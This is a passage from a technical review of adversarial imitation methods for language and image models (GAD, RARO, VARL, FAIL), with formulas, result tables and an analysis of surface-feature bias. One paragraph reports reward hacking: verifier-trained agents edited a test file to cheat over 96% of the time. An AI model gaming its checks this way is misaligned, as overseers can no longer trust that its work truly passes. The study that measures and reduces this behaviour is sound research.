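Newer methods have made adversarial training more stable, partly by showing the discriminator an expert answer and an agent answer to the same prompt. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used this idea to imitate GPT-5-Chat from its text alone. In their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), the discriminator gives each answer a score S and minimises

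−log σ( S(y_E) − S(y) ),

where σ is the sigmoid function, y_E is the expert's answer and y is the agent's. The agent's reward is S(y).

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the ideal score is log(π_E(y|x)/π(y|x)) plus a constant for each prompt. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. GAD therefore uses AIRL's reward and, with an ideal discriminator, follows the gradient of the reverse KL divergence. This fits a toy experiment in which the expert's distribution had several peaks and the agent's could have only one. GAD concentrated on peaks the agent could reach, while cloning spread probability over all of them.

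The same calculation explains self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which has no separate discriminator. SPIN uses β log(π/π_old) as the score, where π_old is the agent's previous policy. With β = 1 and the same loss, the ideal new policy is π_E.

Ye and colleagues trained on 200,000 prompts. They warmed up GAD for one epoch by cloning the expert's answers and training the discriminator, then ran two adversarial epochs. They trained the cloning baseline for three epochs. GPT-4o then scored answers to 500 new prompts, and the expert scored 51.7.

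| Agent | Before training | Cloning | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

The agent and the discriminator had to stay balanced. Without a warm-up for the discriminator, the 7B agent scored 49.0, slightly below cloning. Giving the 3B agent a 7B discriminator lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8.

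### Learning to reason from answers alone

Cloning has a further difficulty when the agent reasons before answering and the demonstrations contain only answers. The probability of an answer a to a question q is then a sum over every possible chain of reasoning z:

π(a|q) = Σ_z π(a,z|q)

There are far too many chains of reasoning to sum over. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) avoids the sum by learning a reward for answers. The gradient for training this reward has the same form as in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning: the reward's average gradient over expert answers minus its average gradient over the agent's answers. Estimating it requires only sampled answers, regardless of the reasoning that produced them.

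Their method, RARO, uses one language model as both agent and discriminator, as does *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026). RARO's discriminator reasons about a pair of answers, then picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. On the mathematics tasks, it earns 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie, so it should declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure. The agent earns 1 if the discriminator picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. When the agent is as good as the expert, ties can give it a steady reward instead of one that depends on the discriminator's guess.

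Half of the discriminator's training pairs come from a replay buffer of past answers. Without it, the agent cycled through old tricks for fooling the discriminator, and training eventually collapsed.

The table compares RARO with cloning and with reinforcement learning from a verifier, a program that checks answers. In Countdown, the agent must write an arithmetic expression that equals 24. DeepMath is a broad set of mathematics problems. The poetry score is how often GPT-5 judged the agent's poem better than the human one.

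| Task and agent size | Cloning | RARO | With a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown accuracy, 1.5B | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath accuracy, 7B | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry win rate, 7B | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

The best other method without a verifier scored 49.3% on DeepMath. RARO's advantage depends on its stabilisers. With a 1.5B agent on DeepMath, RARO scored 41.3%, but removing the replay buffer lowered its score to 35.4%, about the same as cloning's 35.7%.

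### Combining a discriminator with a verifier

A verifier can miss things that matter. A program may pass its tests after a needless rewrite, for example. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine a verifier with a discriminator trained on demonstrations, which people wrote for two of their three tasks. Their method, VARL, gives the agent the reward

R = D(φ(y)) if the answer passes the verifier, and 0 otherwise.

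The function φ selects what the discriminator compares. In bug fixing, it removes the agent's reasoning and leaves the repaired program.

A failed answer gets no reward regardless of D, so the discriminator trains only on answers that pass. Otherwise it could separate the two sources using obvious errors, which the verifier already catches. The discriminator trains for 20 steps before the agent starts to learn. After that, half of its agent samples are recent and half come from a random sample of all earlier passing answers. Its training pauses whenever its accuracy on the latest batch reaches 80%.

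Damani and colleagues say that multiplying the two signals makes correctness the primary objective, but this is true only in that failed answers earn nothing. An agent that passes less often can still earn more: one that passes 60% of the time with an average D of 0.5 earns 0.30, while one that passes 90% of the time with an average D of 0.2 earns 0.18.

They also link the choice of D as the reward to the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which determines the average of an ideal D. But policy-gradient updates hold D fixed, as in the FAIRL example. With an ideal discriminator and no verifier, these updates follow the gradient of KL(π_E‖m), where m is the average of the expert's and agent's distributions. Both divergences are smallest when the agent matches the expert, so the target is the same.

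VARL raised bug-fixing accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as training with the verifier alone. The VARL agent's edits stayed close in size to human ones, while the verifier-only agent rewrote whole programs. Training with the discriminator alone also produced small edits but did not improve accuracy.

In story writing, the verifier was an AI judge. VARL's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. The agent trained with only the verifier won slightly more often, but over half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories.

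The third task was a version of Countdown in which the agent could cheat by editing the test file. Agents cloned from demonstrations and then trained on the verifier cheated over 96% of the time, even with a penalty for moving away from the cloned policy. VARL cheated 1% of the time and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%. Another AI model wrote the demonstrations and cheated in 10% of them, so an exact copy of that model would cheat about 10% of the time. Matching the expert therefore cannot fully explain VARL's lower rate.

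### Adversarial imitation for image models

A flow-matching image model turns noise into an image through a series of small, differentiable steps, so training does not have to rely on policy gradients as GAIL does. *FAIL* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training such a model against a discriminator. FAIL-PD adds noise to a finished image, removes some of it in one step, and passes the discriminator's gradient back through that step. FAIL-PG uses GAIL's reward and a policy gradient.

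The expert data were 13,000 images from Google's Nano Banana Pro, one per prompt, and the agent was the open model FLUX.1-dev. The agent first learned to clone the expert's images, and then the discriminator trained alone for 25 steps. In the adversarial stage, each prompt contributed three images from the agent and one from the expert, and the agent's update treated the expert image as a perfect sample. This mixture follows Hybrid IRL.

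The table gives scores on UniGen-Bench, which tests how well images follow prompts. It also gives the distance between the agent's and expert's images, measured in the features of a separate vision model. Lower distances are better.

| Model | Adversarial steps | Prompt following | Distance × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | – | 51.8 | 18.3 |
| Cloned | – | 58.2 | 9.6 |
| FAIL-PD, no cloning first | 800 | 55.2 | 7.5 |
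| FAIL-PD | 800 | 63.4 | 3.8 |
| FAIL-PG | 400 | 64.8 | 2.5 |

FAIL-PG learned faster but collapsed after about 450 steps, or within roughly 100 if it did not start from a cloned model. Excluding samples that had moved unusually far from the original model let it train for 800 steps. FAIL-PD was still improving after 2,000 steps.

### Quality or surface features

A discriminator can use any difference between the expert's and the agent's outputs to tell them apart, including length. Damani and colleagues tested this in story writing. When the discriminator received full stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the agent's stories swung widely during training. Giving it short summaries of plot, character and style instead made training steadier and raised the verifier's reward. The summaries helped because the researchers had decided in advance which features mattered.

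The evidence for GAD is mixed. Its agents' answers averaged 372 to 439 tokens on the main test set, compared with 329 for the expert and 318 to 329 for the cloned agents. GPT-4o was told to consider the level of detail, so length may have contributed to GAD's higher scores. Ye and colleagues suggest that GAD keeps the original model's answer lengths. This explanation fits the other three test sets better than the main one, where the original models' answers averaged 322 to 345 tokens.

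The cloned agent shared more word sequences with the expert than the GAD agent did but scored lower, so GAD did not simply copy phrases. In almost every comparison, human judges preferred GAD's answers more than half the time, though they may also have favored longer answers. Updating the discriminator clearly helped. With a frozen one, the agent began producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens after about 300 steps.

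RARO provides the best evidence that a discriminator learned to judge correctness. When the discriminator chose among 16 answers from the 7B agent, accuracy on DeepMath rose from 57.8% to 68.4%, with a separate verifier checking the answers. The poetry result is weaker evidence because it depends on GPT-5's subjective judgments. Rewards also oscillated during poetry training, and Cai and colleagues report that the discriminator could favor very different answers at different stages.

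The rewards that IQ-Learn implied also correlated more strongly with surface measures than with correctness. Their rank correlation was 0.64 with word overlap in summarisation and 0.43 with a similar measure in translation, but 0.17 with accuracy in mathematics. Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute the low correlation in mathematics to the accuracy measure, which considers only the final number.

In the image experiments, FAIL-PD without initial cloning came closer to the expert's images than the cloned model did, but followed prompts less well. The distance measure compares two collections of images without pairing them by prompt, so an agent can match the expert's look and still draw the wrong thing. FAIL-PG followed prompts nearly as well when its discriminator received no prompt (a score of 64.2) as when it did (64.8). Much of its improvement may therefore have come from better images in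 general, or from the expert images in each batch.

### Whether the extra training is worth its cost

None of these studies compares cloning with adversarial training at equal computation. GAD and its baseline both ran for three epochs, but GAD also sampled eight answers per prompt and trained a discriminator as large as the agent. Training the 14B agent took about 30 hours on 16 H100 processors. The extra computation may be worthwhile if it allows a smaller model to replace a larger one. The 3B agent trained with GAD scored 48.9, close to the cloned 7B agent's 49.2.

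Cai and colleagues used eight H100s for cloning and 32 for RARO to train the 7B model. More cloning would probably not have closed the gap, because the cloned 7B agent scored 42.3% on DeepMath, below the original model's 44.2%, even though the researchers kept its best checkpoint. Each RARO step took 15% to 32% longer than a step of verifier training, and RARO needed more steps.

Verifier-only training is a fairer comparison for VARL than cloning because it samples the same number of answers as VARL. VARL's smaller edits and lower rate of cheating therefore come from the discriminator, not extra sampling.

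Ma and colleagues include a baseline that also samples from the agent but has no discriminator. It always treats the expert's image as better than the agent's and trains on that preference. After 400 steps, it scored 62.8 for prompt following, compared with 62.2 for FAIL-PD and 64.8 for FAIL-PG. Cloning scored 58.2, so most of the gain over it did not require a discriminator.
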